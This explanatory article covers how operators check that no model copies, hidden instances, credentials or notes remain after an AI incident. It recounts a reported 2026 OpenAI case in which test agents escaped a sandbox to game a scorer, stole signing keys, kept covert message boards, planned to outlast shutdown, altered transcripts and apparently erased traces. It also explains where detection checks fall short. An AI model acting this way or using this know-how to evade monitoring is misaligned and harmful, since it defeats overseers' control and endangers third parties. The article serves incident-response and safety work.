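# Verifying containment after an AI incident: how operators check that no copies or hidden instances remain

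## What can be left behind when an AI system is shut down

Verifying containment means checking, after an AI system has misbehaved and its operator has stopped it, that nothing remains from which the behaviour could start again. What remains might be a copy of the model, a session nobody knew about, a stolen password, or a note that a later session will read. Security teams have long made a similar check after break-ins by human attackers. For AI systems the question became a practical one in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act on a computer, one step after another, instead of only answering questions.)

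Stopping an AI system is easier than confirming that nothing remains. The operator can end every session on its list, but the empty list shows only that the known sessions have ended. It would look the same if a session that never appeared on it were still running. The operator therefore needs evidence from outside its own list, and to look for that evidence it first needs some idea of what could remain. Announcing that nothing remains when something does is a false clearance, which may well be worse than saying nothing because people lift their precautions in response.

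### The parts of a running system

A model is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. As a result, storage usually holds several near-duplicates of a single model. Developers also make derivative models by training an existing model further, compressing it, or training a new model on its outputs. An instance is one running session of a model. Many instances can run from the same weights at once, and ending an instance does not delete or change the weights.

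On its own, a model only turns text into more text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a harness, the software that feeds it tasks, stores its state and carries out the actions the model proposes. To reach the systems where it can do useful work, the harness needs credentials, which are the passwords, tokens and keys that one computer uses to prove to another that it has permission to connect.

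These parts usually sit on different machines. *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the common arrangement. An inference server holds the weights and answers queries. A scaffold server ("scaffold" is another word for harness) runs the agent's loop. It sends the task and the context so far to the inference server, picks out the proposed action from the reply, passes it on to be run, adds the result to the context, and repeats. An execution server runs the agent's commands. Companies split the work this way largely to save money, since one inference service can use expensive chips more efficiently by batching queries from all of a company's projects, and one central scaffold can direct many execution machines. Redwood Research expects even fairly careless developers to end up with something like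 this.

An agent that takes complete control of the machine where its commands run usually does not gain the model's weights, because they are stored elsewhere. This is reassuring for a clean-up. In Redwood Research's example, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude works on somebody's laptop while the weights stay in Anthropic's data centre. The agent is no better placed to reach them than any other outside hacker.

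In small set-ups, though, the harness and the execution machine are often the same computer. The post's author runs a personal agent that way, and the company Sakana AI let its automated "scientist" execute code directly on the machine that ran its scaffold. Some research also requires the weights to be on the execution machine. Even when the machines are separate, the separation depends on how secure the connections between them are. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in July got from a single container to administrator rights over a whole cluster. The architecture is therefore a good reason to think a stray copy of the weights is unlikely, but it can't replace a search, which is why some outside observers asked OpenAI for proof.

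### Where the check belongs in incident response

Security teams divide their response to a break-in into stages. They detect it, contain it, eradicate what the attacker left, and recover. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of the standard American text on the subject, Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines containment as preventing the expansion of an incident. Eradication may then be necessary to remove entry points and anything that would let the attacker persist, for example by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts, and finding and fixing every vulnerability the attacker used. Recovery returns systems to normal operation.

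In an AI incident, containment means stopping the system from acting further, whether or not the operator has found all of it. Eradication means removing the residue (anything left by the incident from which the behaviour could resume) or making it unusable. An operator can contain agents it has never found, for example by cutting a data centre off from the internet, which blocks every agent inside from reaching out. But the operator will want to reconnect at some point, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) points out that if the threat is still there, lifting the containment more or less returns the operator to the start of the incident.

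Many descriptions of incident response still follow revision 2, from August 2012, which drew the work as a circle of four phases:

- preparation
- detection and analysis
- containment, eradication and recovery
- post-incident activity, which fed back into preparation

Nelson and colleagues replaced that text in April 2025. They explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Revision 3 therefore replaces the circle with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, and Respond includes both containment and eradication. Teams apply lessons from every function continuously instead of waiting for a meeting at the end.

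Revision 3 also drops most of the practical instruction, on the grounds that the details change too fast for a static document. A team searching for leftovers will find goals in it but little guidance on how to meet them.

Neither revision makes verification a separate stage. Revision 3 spreads the relevant checks across Respond and Recover. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to look for evidence of persistence while they estimate the incident's size, both on machines they know the attacker targeted and on other likely targets. They warn that doing this superficially can let the incident continue elsewhere indefinitely without the organisation's knowledge. During eradication, responders should identify every affected machine and service. During recovery, they should inspect backups before restoring from them, inspect restored systems before returning them to use, and use criteria to decide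 when to declare recovery over.

The first of these checks relates most directly to hidden copies, and it comes early, when the team is assessing the incident. This order makes sense because if the team misjudges the extent of a break-in, even a thorough cleanup will target the wrong places, and later checks will cover those same places. Gruetzemacher does list verification as a separate step, but puts it before the response and outside the scope of the paper.

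### Six kinds of residue

An agent can act again only if it has a model that responds to calls, a harness that calls the model in a loop, and access to some system it can act on. Each kind of residue provides only some of these, and what is missing largely determines how dangerous the residue is and where signs of it will appear.

| Residue | What it needs in order to resume | Signals it gives off | What removes it |
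|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of weights, including forgotten checkpoints and derivative models | Suitable hardware, a harness, and someone or something to start it | None while in storage; a large transfer during copying; computing load once it runs | Deleting every copy, or encrypting it under a new key |
| Instances still running | Only continued access to hardware or to an inference server | Computing load, model queries, network traffic | Ending the session and whatever would restart it |
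| A harness with working credentials | A model that will answer its queries | Queries from an unexpected account, machine or program | Revoking the credentials, then deleting the program |
| Footholds | An instance (or a person) that knows of them | Odd accounts, logins and outgoing connections; none from an unused key | Deleting accounts and programs, replacing keys, rebuilding machines |
| Stored notes, memory or cached files | A later instance that reads them, or a machine that loads them | Writing and reading in places meant for something else | Wiping or rebuilding the store, and checking backups |
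| Material left with third parties | Whatever the same material would need at home | Mostly signals that only the third party can see | Deletion and key changes by the third party |

A set of weights in storage is a dormant copy, so alarms triggered by activity won't detect it. It can simply be a checkpoint that the operator made and forgot, though the usual worry is a copy that an agent has sent out. On July 23 OpenAI's teams had reported that every workload of the model family involved in the incident was shut down. Six days later they found one more checkpoint, which had been getting little traffic.

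It is harder to decide which derivative models a shutdown should cover. A model trained further from the original may keep or lose the behaviour that prompted the shutdown, and its file name won't show which. A model trained only on the original's outputs may share none of its weights, so a search for matching files would miss it. OpenAI stopped training and inference for the derivatives along with the original, which avoids having to decide model by model.

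Shutting down a model doesn't necessarily mean deleting it. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and cut off research access. Operators may have good reason to keep such a file, since investigators may want to study the model that caused the incident. But the operator then has a known dormant copy, and its safety depends on who has the encryption key.

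A running instance is the most urgent thing to find and in some ways the easiest, because it has to keep using computing resources. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started one. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

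METR's assessment is the best outside evidence on this point, but the companies could withdraw without anyone learning of it and could redact what they had shared. The assessment window also closed on March 16, four months before the Hugging Face break-in, and METR already expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to grow substantially in the following months.

Hidden instances can run in more than one way, and the traces differ. Redwood Research describes an agent that writes its own loop on an execution machine and uses that machine's chips to run a model there. This would leave no evidence on the inference server, but it would show up in the load on the chips. Alternatively, the unauthorised loop could run on the execution machine and send its queries to the company's ordinary inference server. Redwood Research thinks this second arrangement is easier to prevent, since basic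 monitoring at the inference server should catch queries that blatantly serve an unauthorised harness. Such monitoring might miss a loop whose queries resemble ordinary ones.

An agent can therefore survive outside its operator's control even if the weights never left the operator's systems. Its harness is ordinary software, far smaller than the weights, and can run on almost any computer with a network connection. With a credential that the operator's inference service accepts, the harness can use the model remotely. If the company sells public access to the model, a paid account would be enough. Proof that no weights left would not rule out an agent running this way.

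The operator can, however, disable a harness without finding it, because revoking its credential cuts off its access to the model wherever it is running. A copy of the weights on someone else's hardware can't be disabled this way. Without revocation, how long the danger lasts depends on how long the credential remains valid. Red Hat (2026), a software company, has published a design for agent systems that gives each agent a verifiable, short-lived credential instead of a fixed key, so a forgotten credential soon expires. The agents in the OpenAI incident obtained, among many other things, access tokens valid for a year.

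The leftovers that security teams know best are footholds, meaning accounts, stolen keys and installed programs that allow a return. Responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Such a count can mislead, because some keys sign other credentials, and anyone who holds one can create new administrator credentials at will. OpenAI observes that agents with such a key did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target system. Deleting accounts therefore achieves little until the operator replaces the signing key. An unused key is also no easier to detect than a dormant copy of the weights, so the operator must work out from old logs which keys an agent could have read, and replace all of them.

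Notes and cached files can let a later agent continue an earlier one's work, even though they look like the least threatening remnants. They are inert, and malware scanners don't look for notes in plain English. OpenAI's agents had used an internal store for software packages as a message board, where they passed each other requests, credentials and working methods, at first in files and later in folder names. An instance that found these messages could continue from where the others had got to. A harness's own saved memory can carry an agent's intentions forward in the same way, and agents are meant to read it.

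Cached files can do harm even if no one reads them. In one case, an agent got its own software image stored under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image would have received and run the substitute. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any machine had made such a request.

Clean-up work can preserve this sort of material. Responders who take a compromised server offline usually keep its storage as evidence, as OpenAI's did in early July, and automatic backups may have copied the notes before anyone knew what they were. An operator that wipes a server and then restores last week's backup may put the notes back, which is why NIST advises inspecting a backup before restoring from it.

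Third parties could hold any of the kinds of material described above. The operator cannot search for it or delete it there without their cooperation, and may not know whom to ask. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions two such places besides Hugging Face: a customer's environment at the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another, unnamed service. The Decoder reports four accounts on four services, two of them with read-only access, and adds that the models used public code-paste sites and screenshot tools. OpenAI reported no evidence of wider impact on those providers. However, paste sites keep what people paste into them, and a credential that an agent has posted publicly is available to anyone, including human attackers.

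### A surviving copy and a recurrence

Looking for these six kinds of remnants relies on the same assumption as ordinary malware removal, that the problem can return only if something survives. A computer worm is a particular program, so if a team deletes every copy and closes the hole it came through, the worm is gone from those machines unless someone releases it again. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) judge the usual anti-malware tools (firewalls, malware detection, monitoring of individual machines) essential for AI incidents but possibly insufficient, mainly because a system might gain control over resources before anyone notices. These tools may also be insufficient in much less dramatic cases, for a different reason.

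An escape can happen again even if no copy of the AI agent remains. The agent found its way out of the test environment by working on a problem, and a fresh instance of the same model, given the same problem in the same environment, may find the same way out. During the July incident, one agent gained full control of the machine running its sandbox, and later that night a second agent independently gained the same access.

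If an operator runs *N* fresh instances independently, and each has a chance *p* of finding a way out of containment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a thousand instances and *p* at one in a thousand, this is about 63 per cent. Real instances may do better than the formula, because one that succeeds can leave a note for the others.

Like a human attacker, a model can return even if it left nothing behind, but in the model's case the operator itself brings the attacker back by resuming ordinary work. The operator can therefore decline to run the model, an option that victims of human hackers don't have. It can also change what provokes the behaviour. OpenAI found that tasks no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of its test and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing those tasks would not remove any existing foothold,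 but it would probably make a recurrence less likely.

When agents turn up again where they should not be, the operator has to decide whether its search missed something or the problem has arisen afresh. These cases look alike from outside, but the operator can check whether the new agents use information left by the old ones. If they use an old password or go straight to a hidden file, they have inherited something, and the search was incomplete. If they fail at first and then find a new route, that suggests the problem has arisen afresh.

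OpenAI's early-July clean-up is the best example so far. Its security team rebuilt the package store on July 6, which OpenAI says cleared the message board as a side effect. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, but by July 8 agents were on the internet again by a different path and had started a new board, this time in the folder names. The model behind these agents had been in training while the old board was open, and OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. Although the new board looks like a rediscovery, some of what the model learned from the old one may have remained in its weights, which OpenAI was running deliberately.

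One model can also use material that another left behind. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the cache, and used it to regain administrator access. Even if OpenAI had already deleted every copy and ended every instance of the first model, that material would still have been available to the second.

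## The OpenAI clean-up of July 2026, step by step

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could attack software, on a network meant to be isolated from the internet. Agents taking the test got out through the package server, an internal server from which they fetched software. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, did some. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 agents on the agents' message board, some 700 of which joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting answers they got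 by cheating. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

Almost all public information about the clean-up comes from the technical report that OpenAI released on August 26. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But it asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at July 7 to 13, a period that started the day after the first clean-up ended and finished six days before the second began. Forlini also notes that OpenAI published no code, whereas Hugging Face's account included code and evidence from its systems. Readers can find a few gaps and contradictions in OpenAI's account, but they can't check it against the records.

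At each stage OpenAI acted on a belief about what had happened, and something then turned up that did not fit.

| Stage | What OpenAI believed | What remained | How it came to light | Kind of residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 5–6: package server rebuilt | Agents had taken over one server | The agents themselves, and further flaws in the server software | An alert on July 19, eleven days after agents got back online | Possibly none: the agents could start afresh |
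| July 7–19: tests running again | The rebuild had solved the problem | A stolen signing key and code for using it | Agents of another model found it before any human did | A foothold, stored as cached files |
| July 20: accounts removed, second rebuild begun | The trouble was internal to OpenAI | Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account | Responders read files they had preserved | Material left with a third party |
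| July 23–25: model family shut down | Every workload had stopped | One checkpoint still receiving queries | OpenAI does not say | A copy of the weights, still in service |

### The first clean-up, July 5–6

Agents had been writing files to the package server since at least April 20. In late May an internal team saw them leaving messages there and reaching the internet without permission. On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over the server, and the next day a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, one of the two important revelations in OpenAI's report is that staff saw the message board several times,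 let the work continue and did not pass the information up.

The clean-up began only after the agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on July 4. The people restoring it found an administrator account that no one had authorised, unfamiliar repositories, and installed scripts that could run commands. On July 5 OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, less than five and a half hours after responders had opened a security incident. OpenAI had stopped giving new research jobs the shared credential that agents had been exploiting, blocked the routes they had used, and restricted the kinds of request they could make. The same day it told JFrog, the maker of the server software, about the flaw. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

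The response was fast and fairly standard for a break-in at a single server, which is evidently what the responders thought had happened. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. The clean-up therefore dealt with the server but not the agents. A letter to OpenAI from the office of US Representative Casar complains that the company let evaluations continue after both the June 27 and July 5 warnings.

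By the afternoon of July 6, the logs showed three failed attempts to get out, which gave some reason to think the repair had worked. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached a public website. They later relied on a separate, previously unknown flaw. Sixteen hours after first reaching the website, they started a new message board, and on July 9 the server issued them the year-long access tokens without requiring an account. Their attempts to turn those tokens into administrator rights failed, at least for the time being. OpenAI did not detect the renewed activity until July 19.

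The agents may not have needed anything left over from before to do this, since they were still running and the server had other holes that OpenAI had not closed. If so, the first clean-up failed more because it covered too little than because responders missed something they were looking for. Still, OpenAI's account does not rule out that something survived. According to its timeline, agents created two administrator accounts on June 26, but its description of July 5 mentions responders finding one. The rebuild probably removed both, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. The timeline also lists agents' messages on a second package server on June 17, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone cleaned that server.

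### The reused signing key

On July 13, agents stole the rebuilt server's signing key, used it to create an administrator token, and listed the server's users, groups and permissions with that token. OpenAI did not know about the theft, so nobody looked for the key or replaced it for six days.

On July 19, agents of a different model found the key material in the server's cache, where they could read it without logging in. The cache also held code for making tokens and what they needed to decrypt the key. They used the resulting access to gain administrator rights over the cluster of machines around the server. OpenAI does not date the leftover material. But the only theft of the signing key it describes took place on July 13, a week after the first rebuild, so the material probably accumulated after July 5, while responders thought they had finished, rather than being missed that day.

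A search for strange accounts or unfamiliar running programs would have found nothing, because the foothold was a key stored as a few files among many others in a software cache. Finding it would have required searching that cache for secrets. Deleting the files would not have been enough either, because OpenAI's investigators established that an earlier test run had also sent a signing key to an external site, and only replacing the key would disable a copy there. OpenAI says it rebuilt the surrounding infrastructure and later removed the package server from that research environment, which would have left little there for the old key to unlock. It does not separately say that it replaced the key.

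At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server, and this alert finally set off the second clean-up. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the hours between, agents read 956 secrets from a company store. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), these included credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert.

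Each secret may give access to something until its owner replaces it, so there are many possible footholds. OpenAI does not say how many secrets it has replaced. It also does not report that agents used the monitoring tool's credentials, but responders would need to rule this out before treating a lack of alerts from the tool as a good sign.

### The second clean-up, July 20

In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods (the units in which the cluster runs software) that models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for the message board and removed the 22 administrator accounts. These figures include only what responders found, and OpenAI does not explain how they searched or whether they searched twice.

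OpenAI gives creation dates for only three administrator accounts, the two from June 26 and one from July 19, which responders deleted about eight hours after an agent created it. If any of the 22 accounts was older than July 6, the first rebuild had carried it over. If they were all newer, agents had created them on a server that OpenAI thought it had fixed. The two cases need different repairs, and OpenAI's write-up doesn't show which one occurred.

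The six pods may also be an undercount of what had been there. OpenAI's timeline has an entry at 17:11 on July 19, twenty-six minutes before responders began stopping the runs, for the deletion of pods and storage volumes that agents had created. It does not say who deleted them. The timing suggests that the agents tidied up after themselves, in which case responders arrived to find only part of what the agents had built. (The agents had also tried to alter their own transcripts during the tests.)

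OpenAI relied on rebuilding to deal with anything it could not list. It reinstalled the worker machines it knew agents had compromised and removed the known footholds. It then started a full rebuild of the cluster, the service that managed it, the database and the storage. A rebuild can remove undiscovered footholds, provided that everything put back is clean. In its August report, OpenAI said the rebuild had started but gave no completion date.

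OpenAI also contained the agents far more tightly than in early July. It blocked ExploitGym from running, initially denied all outgoing network access to jobs in the research environment, and required each job to run inside its own small virtual machine. OpenAI had restarted cyber tests within about a day after the first clean-up, but this time it did not automatically clear even lower-risk tests to resume.

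A discovery outside OpenAI's network changed the investigation. From July 9 to 13, agents had used somebody else's account at an external storage service to store credentials and attack files. Responders copied the files before starting to remove them, and found credentials belonging to Hugging Face among the copies. When OpenAI got in touch, two of those credentials had already been replaced after a break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

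Until then OpenAI had seen no connection between the July 19 alert and the break-in that Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. If responders had simply deleted the depot, they would have removed the residue but lost some of the best evidence of where else to look. OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day.

### Shutting down the model, July 23–29

Blocking ExploitGym stopped a test but not the model, which other research jobs may have kept using for up to three days. OpenAI writes that by July 23 all workloads of the model family "were reported shut down" and the weights "were locked down". It does not explain who reported the shutdowns or what locking down the weights involved.

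On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the research model and its derivatives. OpenAI does not explain what was left to stop if every workload had already ended. The July 23 report may have covered only the workloads that teams knew about, or the July 25 step may have been a standing ban on starting new ones.

OpenAI shut down the overlooked checkpoint on July 29, four days after it had stopped inference for the research model. OpenAI doesn't say how it found the checkpoint. The mention of low traffic may mean that someone was monitoring the load on inference servers, but someone could also have found it in a list of stored checkpoints. Anyone who wants to repeat the search would need to know which method was used, because monitoring traffic would never reveal a dormant copy.

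OpenAI also does not say who or what was sending the queries. The most likely source seems to be a forgotten research job, and nothing in the report suggests that agents had hidden the checkpoint. Still, a model that is answering queries should be among the easiest to find, yet this one kept running after an instruction to shut everything down, at a time when the whole company was paying attention.

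Part of the explanation is probably that OpenAI had no central way to stop evaluation workloads. In August it was still developing tools to find and halt them across the company by type of workload, agent or task. Without such tools, a shutdown may depend on each team reporting on its own jobs, and a checkpoint that no team considers its own would be missing from every report.

OpenAI next isolated the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed "available copies" from their original research locations, and began rekeying them, which means encrypting them under a new key so that the old one no longer opens them. It gives no dates for these steps and says only that the rekeying had begun. The phrase "available copies" would not cover a copy that nobody could locate.

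The shutdown did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which stayed on the market. OpenAI argues that the commercial version runs under safeguards that were switched off in the test. In an evaluation OpenAI built after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold under the harness and instructions that ChatGPT uses. This is a reasonable argument about the risk of recurrence, though it rests on OpenAI's own preliminary tests.

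OpenAI describes the model that picked up the signing key on July 19 as a relative of Astra, its next public model, with different later training. Mowshowitz counts this as the report's other important revelation. OpenAI says the July 23 shutdown covered "the family of internal-only research models", but it is unclear whether that family included the July 19 model. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it said Astra was not the model behind the Hugging Face incident, which does not establish whether the July 19 model was shut down.

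### Whether any weights left

OpenAI does not say in the technical report whether agents copied weights out of its systems, or whether anyone checked. It says the incident had no impact on customer data or on the functioning and availability of its products, but does not include the weights in that statement. It mentions them only when it describes locking them down and, later, moving and re-encrypting the checkpoints.

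There are decent reasons to think that no model weights left OpenAI. The agents were trying to pass a test, and according to METR and Redwood Research, they attacked Hugging Face to understand the scorer. A copy of their own weights would not have helped with that. The part of OpenAI that they took over was the environment where agents' commands run, and companies usually keep weights elsewhere. The transfers OpenAI describes are also modest. The largest file whose size it gives is a 731 MB dataset, which agents brought into its network through the package server, and the weights of a leading model are far larger.

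However, the agents had working routes to the internet for eleven days before anyone intervened. By then they had administrator rights over a cluster and had read hundreds of secrets whose full contents OpenAI has not described. They had also set up equipment that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to traffic from the internet. The changes OpenAI lists after the incident include detection of data theft and of unusually large transfers. If those detectors were new, its July records may be weakest on whether data left its systems.

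OpenAI has since made one remark about where its weights are kept. In November, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters, current and former insiders had concerns about the company's security, including overly broad access to internal documentation. OpenAI replied that its shared code repository does not contain model weights and that separate systems with restricted access protect its most sensitive projects. This makes it less likely that an agent came across weights while reading code, but it doesn't establish whether agents reached the separate systems. On the public evidence a stolen copy looks improbable, and OpenAI could strengthen that conclusion considerably by stating what it searched.

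### The wider review

The July clean-up dealt with one set of break-ins. OpenAI has since spent months reviewing what its agents did elsewhere, and the review is still going on.

Another message board came to light on DseWiki, a German programming wiki. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes more than 15,000 edits made over about two months, starting in May. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Some messages discussed how to preserve communications after a shutdown. For a time, the site's moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while agents created about 400. Some agents noticed the order of the deletions and made backup pages that the moderator would reach last. The edits stopped on June 22, but clearing the remaining pages took another five weeks.

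Going by those dates, some of the pages were still online during both of OpenAI's clean-ups. Rebuilding the package server could not have affected them, and an agent with web access could have read them. Nobody has shown that any agent did so after July 6. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on September 9, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited the use of public websites as evidence of a more sprawling campaign than the company had disclosed.

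In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first batch under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On September 25, two months after it had stopped the research model, OpenAI said that it was still reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives two examples. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for retrieving government data. Agents also took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

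Neither case appears to have exposed anything confidential, but a clean-up still has to track down keys an agent has found and pages it has posted. OpenAI warned the agencies involved, and hours after the disclosure it paused training of its latest models. Transluce, a company that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

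The known extent of the problem grew again on November 16, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing, citing at least 80 incidents. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the complaint, OpenAI had told dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, sometimes reaching employees' personal data, and most of these episodes had not been public. These are allegations, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It points to its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, new ways of stopping dangerous tasks and a response team on call around the clock.

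OpenAI also announced in November that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems among the material they can receive. Their assignments concern how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors its models. As ITPro describes the work, none of the four is assigned to check whether the July clean-up found everything.

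## Searching the operator's own systems and records

An operator can start checking its clean-up with the storage, machines and logs it controls, since it needs nobody's permission to read them. OpenAI's technical report describes what responders removed in July. It doesn't mention comparing stored files with the model weights, accounting for the hours its chips were in use, or comparing the volume of outgoing traffic with the size of a model. OpenAI may have done some of these checks without reporting them.

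Most of these checks compare two records that should match, such as the list of approved jobs and the hours when the chips were busy. If they don't match, someone has to find out why. The comparison is most useful when the records come from separate systems, because a single mistake or compromised server is unlikely to distort both in the same way.

### Listing every model

The search starts with an inventory of every checkpoint, derivative and deployment of the affected model. For each one, the operator needs to know where the files are, which model they came from, which jobs use them and which key encrypts them. The obvious source is the model registry, the database where a developer records its models, but it contains only what people or training software enter. Research produces many models that nobody registers, such as when someone saves an extra checkpoint before a risky change or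 copies the weights to a faster disk. The low-traffic checkpoint that OpenAI found on July 29 was probably missing from such a list.

The operator can catch some of these by rebuilding the list from other records. Training logs show which jobs saved checkpoints and where. The storage system can list every file large enough to be part of a model, and each inference server can report which weights it has loaded. A model running on a server but absent from the registry is worth investigating, as is a registered checkpoint missing from its usual place. Models trained only on the original's outputs are the hardest to list, because their only link to the original may be a line in another project's training-data records.

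### Matching files by their hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, and changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. The operator computes the hashes of all the affected weight files, then scans its storage for matches. This finds exact copies even in unexpected places or under misleading names.

A search by file hash finds only exact copies of the weights. Saving them in another format changes the hash, as does compressing them, encrypting them, storing the numbers at lower precision or training the model a little further. A slower search can find some of these altered copies by opening each large unencrypted file and comparing a sample of its numbers with the original's. It can detect a lightly retrained model because the numbers usually stay close to those it started from. It would miss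 an encrypted copy, or a model still running from memory after someone has deleted its file.

Scanning is also slow. At 10 gigabytes a second, reading one petabyte (a thousand terabytes) takes about 28 hours, and a large developer may have many petabytes. Searching by file size first makes the job manageable, but it misses weights that someone has split into small files.

### Accounting for computing time

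A running model occupies accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI computations. The operator can multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period, subtract the time chips spent on approved jobs, idle or under repair, and check whether any hours remain unaccounted for.

In a large company, the leftover chip-hours are a coarse measure that can miss a hidden copy. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. A model with one terabyte (1 TB) of weights needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it, and 16 is a more practical number. Sixteen chips running all month use 11,520 chip-hours, or 0.16 per cent of the total. If the accounts are accurate only to within one per cent, that use is too small to distinguish from error.

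Comparing records machine by machine works better than comparing totals. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, lists who had each chip at each hour, and the chip's load and power readings show whether it was working. A machine that draws full power while the scheduler lists it as idle needs an explanation, however small its share of the total.

Comparing chip hours with approved jobs can reveal an instance that nobody approved, but not what an approved one is doing. It would miss a hidden instance running inside an approved job, because the hours would look legitimate. It would also miss a harness that queries the company's ordinary inference server. To find the harness, the operator has to check that server's query records account by account. The comparison would not have flagged the agents that attacked Hugging Face either, because they belonged to approved test runs.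 OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those runs, according to the METR and Redwood Research report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### Checking who read the weights

A program has to read a model's weights before it can copy them elsewhere. Storage systems can log every read, and the service that holds the encryption keys can log every time a program requests one. In normal use, the only readers should be training jobs, inference servers loading a model, backup software and a few researchers. Any other reader deserves attention, as does a familiar one that suddenly reads every file of a model when it normally reads only a few.

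Checking the access logs for reads of the weights covers an earlier step than any check on traffic, which makes a clean result more valuable. If the logs are complete and show that only the inference servers read the weights, the remaining question is whether anyone compromised those servers. The servers already hold the weights in memory, so an attacker could copy the weights from there without another read appearing in the logs.

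Searches are usually difficult because the logs are incomplete or ambiguous. Read logs are bulky, so operators may keep them briefly or never switch them on. Someone using a stolen credential appears in the logs as its owner, and when many jobs share a credential, the logs can't show which job used it. OpenAI's research jobs shared one for the package server until July. Operators can make a later search easier by reducing the number of people and programs with access in advance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive, begun in April, that cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data.

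### Comparing outgoing traffic with the size of the weights

Weights are large, so moving them takes time. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers) stored at one byte each takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that size by the connection speed gives the minimum time needed to transfer a copy.

| Sustained speed | Time to move 1 TB | Time to move 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
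| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days |

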